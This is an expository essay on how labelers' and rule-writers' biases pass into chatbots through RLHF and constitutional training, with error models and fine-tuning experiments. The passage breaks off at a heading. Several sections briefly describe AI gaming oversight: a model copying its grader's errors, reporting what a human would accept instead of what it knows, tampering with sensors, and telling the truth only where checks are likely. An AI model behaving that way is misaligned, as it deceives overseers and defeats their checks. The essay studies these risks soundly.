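# Disclosing and partly canceling a trainer's biases when teaching a chatbot what is true

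## How a trainer's judgment enters a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further on judgments about which answers are good and, for factual questions, which are true. People make these judgments or write the rules by which another model makes them. The chatbot may take on leanings from these people's political, religious and cultural backgrounds along with their knowledge. Researchers have proposed to limit this by disclosing who the trainers are, having trainers examine their own assumptions, and combining trainers who differ.

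The word "trainer" covers several jobs. Labelers paid by the developer write example answers or rate the model's answers. The developer's employees write the labelers' instructions and sometimes a longer set of rules for the chatbot itself. A language model can also be a trainer when the developer has it rate answers by written rules.

### One question, from example answer to reply

Economists have studied for decades whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment and still disagree, which leaves room for a trainer's opinion. The steps below come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The minimum-wage replies are invented. The account is old, but OpenAI has not published a newer one in the same detail. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed five developers'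 documents in *Decoding Alignment* and found nothing further in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models about how the company hired or selected labelers.

Pretraining happens before any labeler is involved. At each word in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. A pretrained model can continue a sentence about the minimum wage in the style of a union pamphlet or an economics textbook, depending on how the sentence begins.

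A labeler then writes an example answer. One labeler might write that employers hire fewer people when labor costs more (reply A). Another might write that moderate increases have had little effect on jobs (reply B). A cautious one might write that economists disagree and that much depends on the size of the increase (reply C). Even if everything the labeler writes is true, the choice and order of the studies mentioned favor a side. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, teaches the model to predict the labeler's words, just as it earlier learned to predict text from the web. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and trained the model on the examples sixteen times. If the example on wages is reply A, the model becomes more likely to give reply A and replies like it.

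Next, the model produces several replies to a prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI showed its labelers four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply. To save money, it had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, so the ranking of replies on the minimum wage could rest on one person's opinion.

It could also rest on the opinion of the person who wrote the instructions. OpenAI's researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty, which would favor reply C. This instruction may have led InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the system had learned to hedge as a result.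 The researchers also answered labelers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they selected labelers partly for agreement with their own ratings. They acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected their preferences as well as those of the roughly 40 people they had hired.

The developer cannot have a person rate every reply that the model might ever produce, so it trains a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

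probability that a labeler prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a labeler will prefer B, and if B scores one point higher, it predicts about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible, whatever the reasons for those choices. The reward model then scores replies that nobody has rated. A preference that a labeler showed on the minimum wage may therefore affect scores on rent control, though this would have to be tested.

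Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on the particular labelers it learned from. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. Most of what they had learned was therefore common to the whole pool. This is some reassurance about individual quirks, but the test did not measure the influence of opinions that the whole pool shared.

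The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty, weighted by a number called β, keeps the chatbot close to its fine-tuned version. This step can amplify a lean in the labelers' preferences. Suppose labelers prefer reply B to reply A in 60 percent of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model that predicts this split exactly scores B about 0.41 points higher than A. Maximizing the score minus the penalty multiplies the chatbot's earlier odds of giving B rather than A by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1 and the two replies began with equal odds, B ends up about 58 times as likely as A. Real training stops short of this optimum, and InstructGPT's objective also included a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Even so, a modest majority among labelers can become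 a nearly uniform answer from the chatbot, and the user sees only that answer.

Engineers call the sequence of ratings, reward model and reinforcement learning "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes it as the dominant method for training on people's preferences, but notes that alternatives such as direct preference optimization are becoming more common. These alternatives train the chatbot directly on the labelers' comparisons, without a reward model, so the labelers' judgments still influence the chatbot.

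### Ratings by a model under written rules

Developers increasingly have a model do part of the rating. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method used at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the first phase, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as before. In the original experiment, model ratings replaced human ratings only for harmlessness, and people still rated helpfulness.

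On the minimum wage, a principle might favor the more balanced answer, or the one that better reflects economic research. These two principles could lead to different replies, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the subject. A labeler's opinion affects only the comparisons that labeler rated, while a bias in the wording of a principle can affect every comparison to which the model applies it. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles, which they said they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they recommended that a larger group of stakeholders revise them. They also saw an advantage in having so few, since anyone can read ten principles but nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of ratings.

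The word "balanced" in a principle leaves open what counts as balance, and Coyne points out that the rating model fills in the meaning from its pretraining text. The rating therefore reflects both the rule-writer's judgment and patterns in web text.

The method is now part of ordinary product training. Anthropic has Claude use the company's constitution, a long statement of intended values and behavior, to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and it can train later versions of Claude on the results. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models as authors, so Claude models helped write the rules as well as rate the responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behavior. One section of the Model Spec is titled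 "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI connects with a commitment to open debate on controversial topics.

### The inheritance claim and the pretraining explanation

According to the inheritance claim, trainers' political, religious and cultural leanings pass into a chatbot through the judgments just described. For example, a labeler who favors higher minimum wages might rank reply B above reply A for that reason. If the question is whether the Exodus took place as the Bible tells it, a devout labeler might mark down an answer for stressing the lack of archaeological evidence for a mass departure from Egypt, while a secular labeler might mark one down for omitting it. Cultural leanings can be harder to notice. A labeler who learned at school that Gutenberg invented printing with movable type may accept that answer without checking it, although Chinese printers used movable type about four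 centuries earlier.

The three cases are hypothetical, but the people who train chatbots take the possibility seriously. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labelers' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may have affected some of the ratings. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Chalkidis argues that current models show a clear Western ideological bias and that current training methods may flatten cultural differences. However, a Western bias in the models' output does not by itself show that labelers caused it.

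A chatbot's bias may come mainly from bias in the books, articles and web pages used to pretrain it, with trainers adding comparatively little. If those texts more often contain the view that minimum wages eliminate few jobs, the model will tend to produce that view before any labeler has seen a reply. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report a correlation that fits this explanation and is already present in most models before fine-tuning, though they caution that it does not establish a cause.

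The two explanations can both be partly right. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, accepts that a model that has only been pretrained mirrors the values in its text, but he argues that developers can change those values considerably in later training. He adds that the values need not be the developers' own, because outsiders could supply the rules. Better judgments from trainers would remove, at the source, any bias that the trainers introduce. But even a perfectly fair trainer would have to notice and correct any bias the model had already learned from its text.

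### Settled facts, disputed facts and questions of value

So far "lean" has meant a consistent tilt toward one political, religious or cultural side. A lean may or may not be an error. "Bias" here has the narrower meaning of a systematic departure from the truth, so a trainer can be biased only on questions that have a true answer.

It is a settled fact that the US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009. A trainer who rewards a different figure is wrong, and anyone can check. Canceling the bias means correcting the chatbot's answer to $7.25.

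Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a disputed fact. The question has a true answer once someone specifies the size of the increase, the place and the period, but the available evidence may not be enough to establish it. A trainer can be biased about such a question without anyone being able to measure the bias directly. A reasonable target is an answer that reports the evidence in proportion to its strength, including how uncertain it is. Such an answer need not give each side equal space, since the evidence may favor one of them.

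Suppose raising the minimum wage would increase pay for many workers but put a few out of work. Whether a government should raise it is then a question of value. Some philosophers hold that such questions also have true answers, but people with opposed values have no agreed way to check them. We can therefore observe a lean but cannot measure it as a bias, because there is no accepted truth to measure it against. The target for "canceling" it might instead be a fair account of the main positions, an answer consistent with the opinions of a defined population, or a policy that a legitimate body has chosen.

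Coyne distinguishes these targets by asking why a developer should heed its labelers at all. Labelers may serve as an extension of the designers, in which case a good labeler answers as the designers would. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the people the chatbot affects. These roles call for different labelers. A developer seeking evidence on employment effects would want people who know the research, and could treat agreement among them as a good sign. A developer seeking evidence on public opinion would want a representative sample, and disagreement within the sample would be part of the finding. Coyne complains that developers often do not say which role they have in mind. OpenAI asked labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a labeler could not tell from this whether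 to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment.

A trainer has to decide which of these kinds a question belongs to. Google's published aim for its first Gemini models, as Chalkidis quotes it, was to give neutral answers based on authoritative consensus facts, and to present several perspectives where no consensus exists. Two trainers following this rule could teach the chatbot different answers about the minimum wage. One who thinks economists have established that it causes job losses would teach the chatbot to state this as fact, while one who thinks the evidence is mixed would teach it to present several perspectives.

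### Disclosure, self-examination and combining trainers

Disclosure means telling the model or the user about a trainer's background or known leanings. For the model, a developer might attach a note, called an evaluation label, to a training example to record that the labeler who judged it favors higher minimum wages. This is meant to let training link the judgment to that kind of labeler instead of treating it as one that everyone would make. For users, a developer can publish its labelers' nationalities and education, or name the authors of its rules.

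In self-examination, trainers deliberately look for the influence of their own background on a judgment. Before ranking the replies on the minimum wage, a labeler might write down which conclusion he or she hopes is true, then ask whether a study of the same quality with the opposite result would have seemed as convincing. Social scientists call this practice reflexivity. They use the related term positionality for the social position and experience that influence what a person judges to be true or fair.

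Combining trainers means drawing on several people, rule-writers or models for the same judgment. A developer can choose them at random or recruit trainers with opposing leanings. The developer must also decide how to combine their judgments. If six out of ten labelers rate reply B as accurate, a majority vote records only that B is accurate, while a method that keeps the proportions records 60 percent, preserving the disagreement. The developer could also give more weight to some labelers, such as those who know the research on wages or those from a group that the answer particularly affects.

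## Why a learner copies its trainer's errors, and which errors cancel

Training rewards a model for agreeing with its trainer, so it rewards truth only where the trainer is right. Suppose a trainer marks 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 50 wrong. A model that always gives the true answer agrees with the trainer 950 times, while a model that predicts the trainer's marks agrees all 1,000 times. If training finds the model with the highest score, that model will repeat the trainer's errors.

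The 950 correct marks do not prevent this, since both models give the same answers to those statements. Their scores differ only on the 50 wrong marks, all of which count against the truthful model. Collecting more marks from the same trainer does not help, because at the same error rate, 100,000 marks would put the truthful model 5,000 points behind.

The copying model does not need a detailed picture of the trainer. Suppose all 50 errors come from the trainer's habit of crediting Europeans with inventions made elsewhere, such as movable type. A model could then score 1,000 by learning this habit and the truth about everything else. A developer who tested it against the same trainer's marks would measure 100 percent accuracy.

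### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a related problem. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planning program that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked fine whatever had happened. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering that people could not see in the pictures. The problem is how to train a system to report such information truthfully.

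A system trained to answer people's questions about the predictions could be a "direct translator," which reports what the prediction model internally represents, or a "human simulator," which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. Both give the same answers in easy cases, where the person can see what happened, so training on those cases doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ when the evidence would mislead the person. If the training data include such cases, with the person's mistaken answers marked as correct, the human simulator scores higher, just as the copying model does with the 50 errors.

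A chatbot that worked like a direct translator would answer a question about the minimum wage using everything it had learned about wages and employment. One that worked like a human simulator would give the answer a labeler would accept after a few minutes' thought. The labeler's political lean affects which answers they accept, so an accurate simulation would include that lean.

The distinction matters only if the model contains knowledge that its trainers lack or do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two studies as evidence that models often do. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can help predict whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labeled examples of true and false internal states and still found patterns in these numbers that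 correspond to truth. Bowman wrote in 2023 that models internally track, with reasonably high precision, which statements are true, and that larger models do this better. A chatbot that repeats its trainer's error about Gutenberg may therefore still contain the correct answer. The implications for disputed facts are less clear, because researchers can confirm that a hidden signal tracks the truth only on statements they already know to be true or false.

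### When copying does not pay

The scoring argument holds only if a model can predict the trainer's errors. If the 50 wrong marks were random misclicks, a model could not tell from a new statement whether the trainer would misclick on it. The best prediction for every new statement would be the true answer, and no model could agree with the trainer more than 95 percent of the time on average. A large model might memorize the 50 misclicks in its training data, especially if it was trained on each example many times, but it would not learn a rule from them that applied to other statements.

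Many real errors are only partly predictable. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 statements concern the history of technology, and all 50 errors are among them, but the model cannot tell which of the 80 the trainer will get wrong. A model that gives the false answer to all 80 agrees with the trainer on 50 of them and on the 920 other statements, so it scores 970, while the truthful model scores 950. If the trainer had made only 30 errors among the 80, the truthful model would score 970 and the copying model 950. A model that must choose a single answer therefore gains by copying only where it can recognize a type of question that the trainer usually gets wrong. A model that assigns probabilities gives some probability to the trainer's errors even where the trainer is usually right. With 30 errors in 80, its best estimate would be a 37.5 percent chance that the trainer marks the false answer as correct.

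An error can also be regular but harder to learn than the truth. A trainer might reject an employment figure only when it comes from a newspaper he distrusts and contradicts something he read in college. Fifty examples may not be enough for the model to learn this rule, and it may already have learned the correct figures in pretraining. It could then give the correct figures even though copying the trainer exactly would score higher.

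But the truth is not always easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions to the camera problem, considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed remedy was to reward answers that vary with the prediction model's internal state, since a simulator that relied only on the visible evidence would ignore most of that state. The review's counterexample is a system that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose and describe any situation consistent with what the person can see. Its answers would vary as required, but they would not be translations of the internal state. The same difficulty could arise with the minimum wage, where it may be easier to learn what educated people usually believe than to weigh dozens of conflicting studies.

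An outside check changes the scores. A program can verify a mathematical proof, and a developer can wait to see whether a forecast about unemployment comes true. If such checks replaced all the trainer's marks, the truthful model would score 1,000 and the copying model 950. Checking only some answers can also work. Suppose the developer checks each answer with probability *p* and otherwise relies on the trainer. On a statement that the trainer gets wrong, the truthful model earns a point with probability *p*, and the copying model earns one with probability 1 − *p*. The truthful model scores higher on average if the developer checks more than half of the answers. If checked answers count nine times as much as the others, checking slightly more than a tenth is enough.

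The model must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. Bowman warned that if it can, standard training may teach it to tell the truth only where a check is likely. In the example, such a model would give the true answer to checked statements and the trainer's answer to the rest, and it would outscore the truthful model. Random checks would prevent this, but a developer cannot check answers to questions that nobody knows how to settle.

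The assumption that training finds the highest-scoring model may also be wrong. In the LessWrong discussion *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)*, one participant calls it "a highly non-trivial claim" that training selects a model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to rewarded answers, and it can reward only answers the model gives. If a chatbot has learned from pretraining that Chinese printers used movable type first, and it never credits Gutenberg during training, a reward model's higher score for the Gutenberg answer may have no effect.

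This objection is weaker for the earlier stages of training. When a model learns from example answers, or a reward model learns from ratings, the algorithm adjusts it toward every answer or rating the trainer supplied, including the wrong ones. The scoring argument shows the direction of these adjustments, but experiments are needed to measure how far a real model moves.

### Yudkowsky's design for a correctable trainer

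A developer could avoid the problem if the model treated the trainer's statements as evidence about the right answer instead of as what defines it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) worked out a design of this kind for a future AI that could understand and improve its own program. He was mainly concerned with the AI's goals, and he used "Friendliness" for the behavior he wanted, roughly that it should benefit people and not harm them. When he proposed the design, his institute had not yet begun to write the program.

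Yudkowsky uses the term "programmer affirmation" for a statement that the system accepts on its programmers' word. His example is "curiosity leads to discoveries". Suppose the system initially gives this claim a probability of 10 percent. It estimates that programmers would affirm the claim 90 percent of the time if it is true and 0.01 percent of the time if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true and affirmed in 9,000, and false but affirmed in 9. After the affirmation, the system should raise its probability to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 percent.

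Almost all of this confidence comes from the assumption that programmers hardly ever affirm something false. If they affirmed 5 percent of false claims, the same statement would raise the probability only to about 67 percent. A system that knew how often its trainers were wrong, and on which subjects, could discount their statements to match. Yudkowsky expected it to learn this from experience. If one in five of the statements programmers called 99 percent certain turned out to be false, the system would learn to treat "99 percent" as 80 percent. He also thought it normal for a system to go along with a programmer's correction for the time being while recording that the correction was probably wrong and attributing the mistake to human bias.

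He extends this treatment from facts to goals, and calls the result "external reference semantics". The system treats its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. If an action has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the action has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. The remaining uncertainty gives the system a reason to accept corrections. A system that was certain of its goals would resist any change to them, because a changed version would no longer pursue the present ones. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should not take "true" to mean "marked true by a labeler".

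Such a system could sometimes spot an isolated mistake from the pattern of its instructions. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic controller whose programmers give it a separate instruction to move each vehicle at 40 miles an hour. For one vehicle they then say 39, and state very low confidence in that number. The system would still consider 40 more likely, because thousands of similar instructions specify 40. But if the programmers had the same wrong speed in mind for every vehicle, the pattern itself would be wrong, and the system would see a correct instruction as a likely mistake.

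To catch such errors, the system would have to examine why programmers say what they do. Yudkowsky calls the causes of their judgments "shapers", which include moral principles, habits of reasoning and beliefs about facts. If a programmer's judgment follows from a sound principle and a false belief, the system can keep the principle, correct the belief and work out a new judgment. For example, a labeler might approve the Gutenberg answer because inventors deserve credit and he thinks Gutenberg was the first to print with movable type. The system would keep the rule about credit and apply it to the Chinese printers. When programmers are not sure of all their reasons, they can mark a judgment as an "anchor" so that the system looks for causes they have not stated.

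The last part of the design, "causal validity semantics", covers errors in the program itself. The system views its code and goals as the result of its programmers' intentions, and it treats anything that interfered with those intentions as a mistake to undo. Yudkowsky suggests starting with typing errors. A programmer types "Fierndly", then corrects it to "Friendly", and the system learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. The system then moves on to decisions she made because she was plainly wrong about a fact. Eventually the programmers could tell the system that its whole design was misguided, and it could agree and change.

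### Whether the standard comes from the programmers

The system needs a standard for correcting the programmers, and if they supply it, their biases may affect the corrections as well. Yudkowsky acknowledges "an unfortunate circularity", since the programmers themselves tell the system that programmers are reliable. He argues that this is not fatal, because the system can test their reliability. He seems right about factual questions, where the system can compare their predictions with what happens, and the result does not depend on their opinion.

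The programmers also supply methods for detecting errors, and these may be wrong too. Yudkowsky answers that a system can use the methods to check a claim as long as errors in the two are more or less independent. A programmer who is wrong about printing may still be right about how to weigh historical evidence. This doesn't work if both errors have the same cause. His example is a deliberate lie, because programmers who lie about a claim may also lie about the methods that would expose them. A bias the trainers share could have a similar effect without any dishonesty. Trainers who distrust economists who find job losses may mark down those findings and also teach the model that such economists are unreliable.

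Programmers can't remove this kind of doubt by telling the system they are trustworthy, since untrustworthy programmers would say the same. Suppose the system reads about human nature and concludes there is a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers greatly overstate their confidence in everything they say. Yudkowsky says its trust in their statements can then never exceed 99.8 percent unless it finds an independent reason to trust them.

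For goals, the standard does come from people. In Yudkowsky's design, the system traces its basic purpose back to its human makers, even if it finds that they were mistaken or lied to it. He tries to make this purpose independent of any particular programmer by basing it on what nearly all humans share. If the preferences of everyone on Earth were combined, selfish wishes would mostly cancel, because each person favors someone different, while altruistic wishes would add up. But the programmers still have to give the system a starting reason to value altruism and distrust rationalization. Yudkowsky called his conclusions about this part of the design very tentative.

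His proposal offers a way to correct a trainer's factual errors where observation can reveal them. It protects much less against an error that everyone shares, because adding more people does not remove it.

### A model of errors that cancel and errors that remain

A simple statistical model makes this precise. Suppose *n* trainers each estimate how many jobs per 1,000 a particular increase in the minimum wage would eliminate. Trainer *i* gives the estimate

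y_i = t + c + b_i + e_i

Here *t* is the true number, *c* is the bias all the trainers share, *b_i* is the trainer's personal bias, and *e_i* is noise, such as a lapse of attention. We assume that the personal biases and the noise are independent of one another and average zero across the people the developer might have hired. The standard deviations σ_b and σ_e give their typical sizes.

The average of the *n* estimates misses the truth by *c*, plus the average personal bias, plus the average noise. Squaring this miss gives *c*², the square of the other two parts together, and a cross term. The cross term is zero on average because *b* and *e* average zero. The variance of an average of *n* independent quantities is the variance of one of them divided by *n*. The expected squared error is therefore

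c² + (σ_b² + σ_e²)/n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 2, σ_b = 3 and σ_e = 4. One trainer then has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 + 16 = 29.

| Trainers averaged | Expected squared error | Square root, in jobs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.25 | 2.1 |
| No limit | approaches 4 | approaches 2.0 |

Going from 1 trainer to 25 removes most of the error, and going from 25 to 100 removes little more. No number of trainers brings the squared error below 4, because all of them are off by 2 in the same direction.

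Personal biases cancel only if the trainers are different people. If one person made 25 estimates, with fresh noise each time, only the noise would average out. The squared error would be 4 + 9 + 16/25, or 13.64, compared with 5 for 25 people. OpenAI's decision to have most InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one labeler each has this drawback. If the same labeler had a personal bias about wages and judged most of the comparisons on that subject, collecting more from that labeler would not have removed the bias.

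Whether a bias is shared or personal depends on whom the developer hires. If all the trainers favor higher minimum wages and therefore underestimate job losses by 3, their bias is shared. If the developer adds an equal number who overestimate them by 3, the two biases cancel. Deliberately choosing trainers with opposite biases works better than choosing at random. Suppose personal bias in the example above consists entirely of these two biases, each held by half the population. Two randomly chosen trainers have an expected squared error of 4 + 25/2, or 16.5, while one trainer from each side gives 4 + 16/2, or 12.

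Balancing trainers from opposing political camps does not guarantee an accurate average, because one camp may be further from the truth than the other. If one is exactly right and the other is off by 6, their average is off by 3, and the developer would have done better to use only the accurate camp. Averaging also does not remove errors that both camps learned from the same schoolbooks.

Majority voting on yes-or-no questions can magnify a shared error. If 25 trainers vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each trainer's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 15 percent of the time, and adding more such trainers lowers that figure further.

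A chatbot learns from trainers in a broadly similar way. If many trainers judge each type of question and the model has no information about who judged what, its best prediction is close to *t* + *c*, the truth plus the shared bias. It cannot learn to predict the noise. This may help explain Bowman's observation that people can teach models to do some simple tasks more accurately than people do. But if one labeler handles all the questions on wages, the model cannot separate that labeler's personal bias from the truth.

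### What disclosure could remove

Suppose trainers disclose their political party, religion and nationality, and these predict 20 percent of the variance of *b*. This figure is also invented, though researchers have measured how well background predicts labelers' judgments. Subtracting the predicted bias from one trainer's estimate removes 20 percent of the variance of 9, or 1.8, which lowers the expected squared error from 29 to 27.2. With 25 trainers, the same correction lowers the error only from 5 to about 4.93, because averaging has already removed most of the personal bias.

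Even a perfect prediction of personal bias would leave a single trainer's squared error at 20, with 16 from noise and 4 from the shared bias. In this example, combining trainers helps far more than disclosing their backgrounds. The comparison would change if personal bias were much larger than noise, or if the developer could afford only one trainer.

The correction must also be about the right size. If a developer assumes that party membership biases trainers twice as much as it does, the correction leaves their estimates just as wrong in the opposite direction. A larger overestimate makes the result worse than no correction. To find the right size, the developer needs to compare how trainers of different backgrounds answer questions with known answers. This comparison could also reveal the bias that the trainers share, which a list of their backgrounds cannot do by itself because it shows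 only how they differ.

Self-examination would act before a trainer records an estimate. If it succeeded, it could reduce the personal bias, and also the shared bias if trainers noticed an assumption they all made. The model gives no evidence on whether people can do this.

### Extension, evidence and authority

The error model requires a true answer *t*. Whether there is one depends on which of Coyne's three roles the labelers have: extensions of the designers, sources of evidence, or authorities.

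On the extension model, a labeler makes a mistake when their answer differs from what the designers would have said, and Coyne notes that the designers then have no reason not to overrule the labeler. Overruling the labeler moves the answer toward the designers' opinion, so if the designers overestimate job losses, the chatbot is taught the same error.

When labelers supply evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine in Coyne's example, designers can be wrong too, and a labeler's disagreement gives them a reason to reconsider. The error model describes this case, and here it makes sense to average estimates, compare them with known answers and adjust for a measured bias.

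Labelers may also supply evidence about what a community believes. That question still has a correct answer, because a definite share of the community holds each opinion, and a poorly chosen sample can get that share wrong. But averaging away a minority view would misrepresent the community.

On the authority model, labelers' decisions count because of whom they represent, so they can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A developer can correct a miscounted vote or an unrepresentative sample, but cannot subtract the labelers' political lean as an error, because there is no independent answer to measure it against. Correcting errors toward the truth therefore makes sense only when labelers supply evidence about what is true.

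Some questions need more than one model. There is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but Coyne applies the authority model to whether a chatbot should say who won or decline to answer, because that choice raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Designers can also combine the extension and evidence models by telling labelers that the designers want the truth, whatever they themselves believe. Designers should then choose labelers for their ability to find the truth.

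Coyne argues that developers often mix the models in ways that defeat their purpose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI preferred labelers who agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time. This suits the extension model, which is how Coyne classifies the project. But if the aim is truth, selecting for agreement can turn personal bias into shared bias, because it favors people who make the same mistakes as the researchers. The labelers' answers would then vary less, which the developer might mistake for a sign of accuracy.

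By contrast, Anthropic did not filter labelers by agreement in its 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant, which Coyne classifies under the evidence model. Its researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but they also discussed hard cases with the labelers in an ongoing Slack channel. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary in practice, but he says it diluted the labelers' judgments with the researchers' own. Under the error model, a mistaken reply in the channel could introduce the same error into many labelers' ratings.

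Coyne accepts agreement among labelers as a good sign on factual questions, but checking for agreement does not detect a bias they all share. Labelers who learned the same wrong date at school will agree on it. For factual questions, Coyne therefore sees more value in a diverse group than in one whose proportions match the population, since people in different situations notice different things.

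### Bowman's reply in 2023

In early 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Bowman responded to the inheritance claim by arguing that a model need not express the values of its makers or of its pretraining text. He cited research in which methods similar to Constitutional AI greatly reduced explicit examples of widely recognized biases, such as racism against Black people. He also mentioned the less intuitive finding that showing a model more examples of unwanted behavior in pretraining can sometimes make it easier to train the model to avoid that behavior later.

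Bowman suggested that independent standards bodies could gather public views on acceptable behavior and turn them into constitutions for developers to follow. This would weaken the link between a chatbot and its developer. The scoring argument would still apply, because training would reward agreement with the body's rules as some person or model applied them. If those rules contained a factual error, the model could learn that error instead of the developer's.

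Bowman's examples also concern biases that people had already recognized. Developers could write a rule against racist language because they knew what to look for. If the developers, the labelers and the standards body all held the same mistaken belief, none of them would have a reason to write a rule against it. Bowman cautioned that the methods could fail in subtle and surprising ways.

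## Training experiments: what passes from trainer to model

In early 2023 the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to give right-leaning answers to political questions. He called the result RightWingGPT, and the work cost him a few hundred dollars. His success shows that a trainer can deliberately give a model a political lean. It leaves open whether a model would also acquire one from answers on a single subject, or from answers that nobody meant to be partisan.

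Researchers have since run more controlled versions of this experiment, in which they train copies of one model on material that differs in slant and keep the rest of the training the same. If the copies then answer differently, the material caused the difference, regardless of what the model had learned in pretraining. An audit of a finished chatbot cannot separate the effects of pretraining text, labelers and written rules, which have all affected its answers.

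The researchers choose how much slant to put in the training material, and the size of the effect depends on that choice. A large effect therefore shows that slanted material can make a model lean, but it does not show how much slant an ordinary labeler who tries to be fair passes on.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether a political lean on one subject spreads to others. They had a language model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer stresses that capital income is concentrated among the rich and that a well-designed system can tax it without widespread avoidance.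 Both are in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend either. Much like replies A and B on the minimum wage, they differ in which findings they select.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, going through the answers four times. They then asked these models about ten subjects that the training answers did not cover, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated each reply on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

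The model trained on right-leaning answers moved right on all ten subjects, by 0.32 on criminal justice and 0.13 on cultural taste. The model trained on left-leaning answers moved left on all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. Even replies about vacations and food shifted. Replies to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved. Both models solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, so the training had not simply damaged them.

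A GPT-4.1 judge might itself be biased, so Graham and colleagues repeated the test without one. They gave the models 159 questions, each with a right-leaning and a left-leaning option, and used a program to count the letters chosen. The right-trained model picked the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time and the left-trained model 84 percent.

Another test compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, with those of Democrats and Republicans. On a measure where a positive number means closer to Democrats, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.047. Left-leaning training raised this to 0.072. Right-leaning training lowered it to 0.008, which removed most of the model's original lean but left it slightly closer to Democrats. The effects were also smaller in Google's Gemma 3, where the two sets of training answers moved the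 model 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left on the judge's scale.

Graham and colleagues suggest that training on answers about taxes affects answers about policing because the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then replies as that person would on other subjects. The model could have learned the necessary associations in pretraining, since people's views on taxes and policing often go together. In one of their tests, models chose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. Right-trained models chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" somewhat more often than the original model did, and left-trained models chose them less often. Some of the shift may therefore come from associations between words, since a person's politics wouldn't explain a preference for "starboard".

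### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

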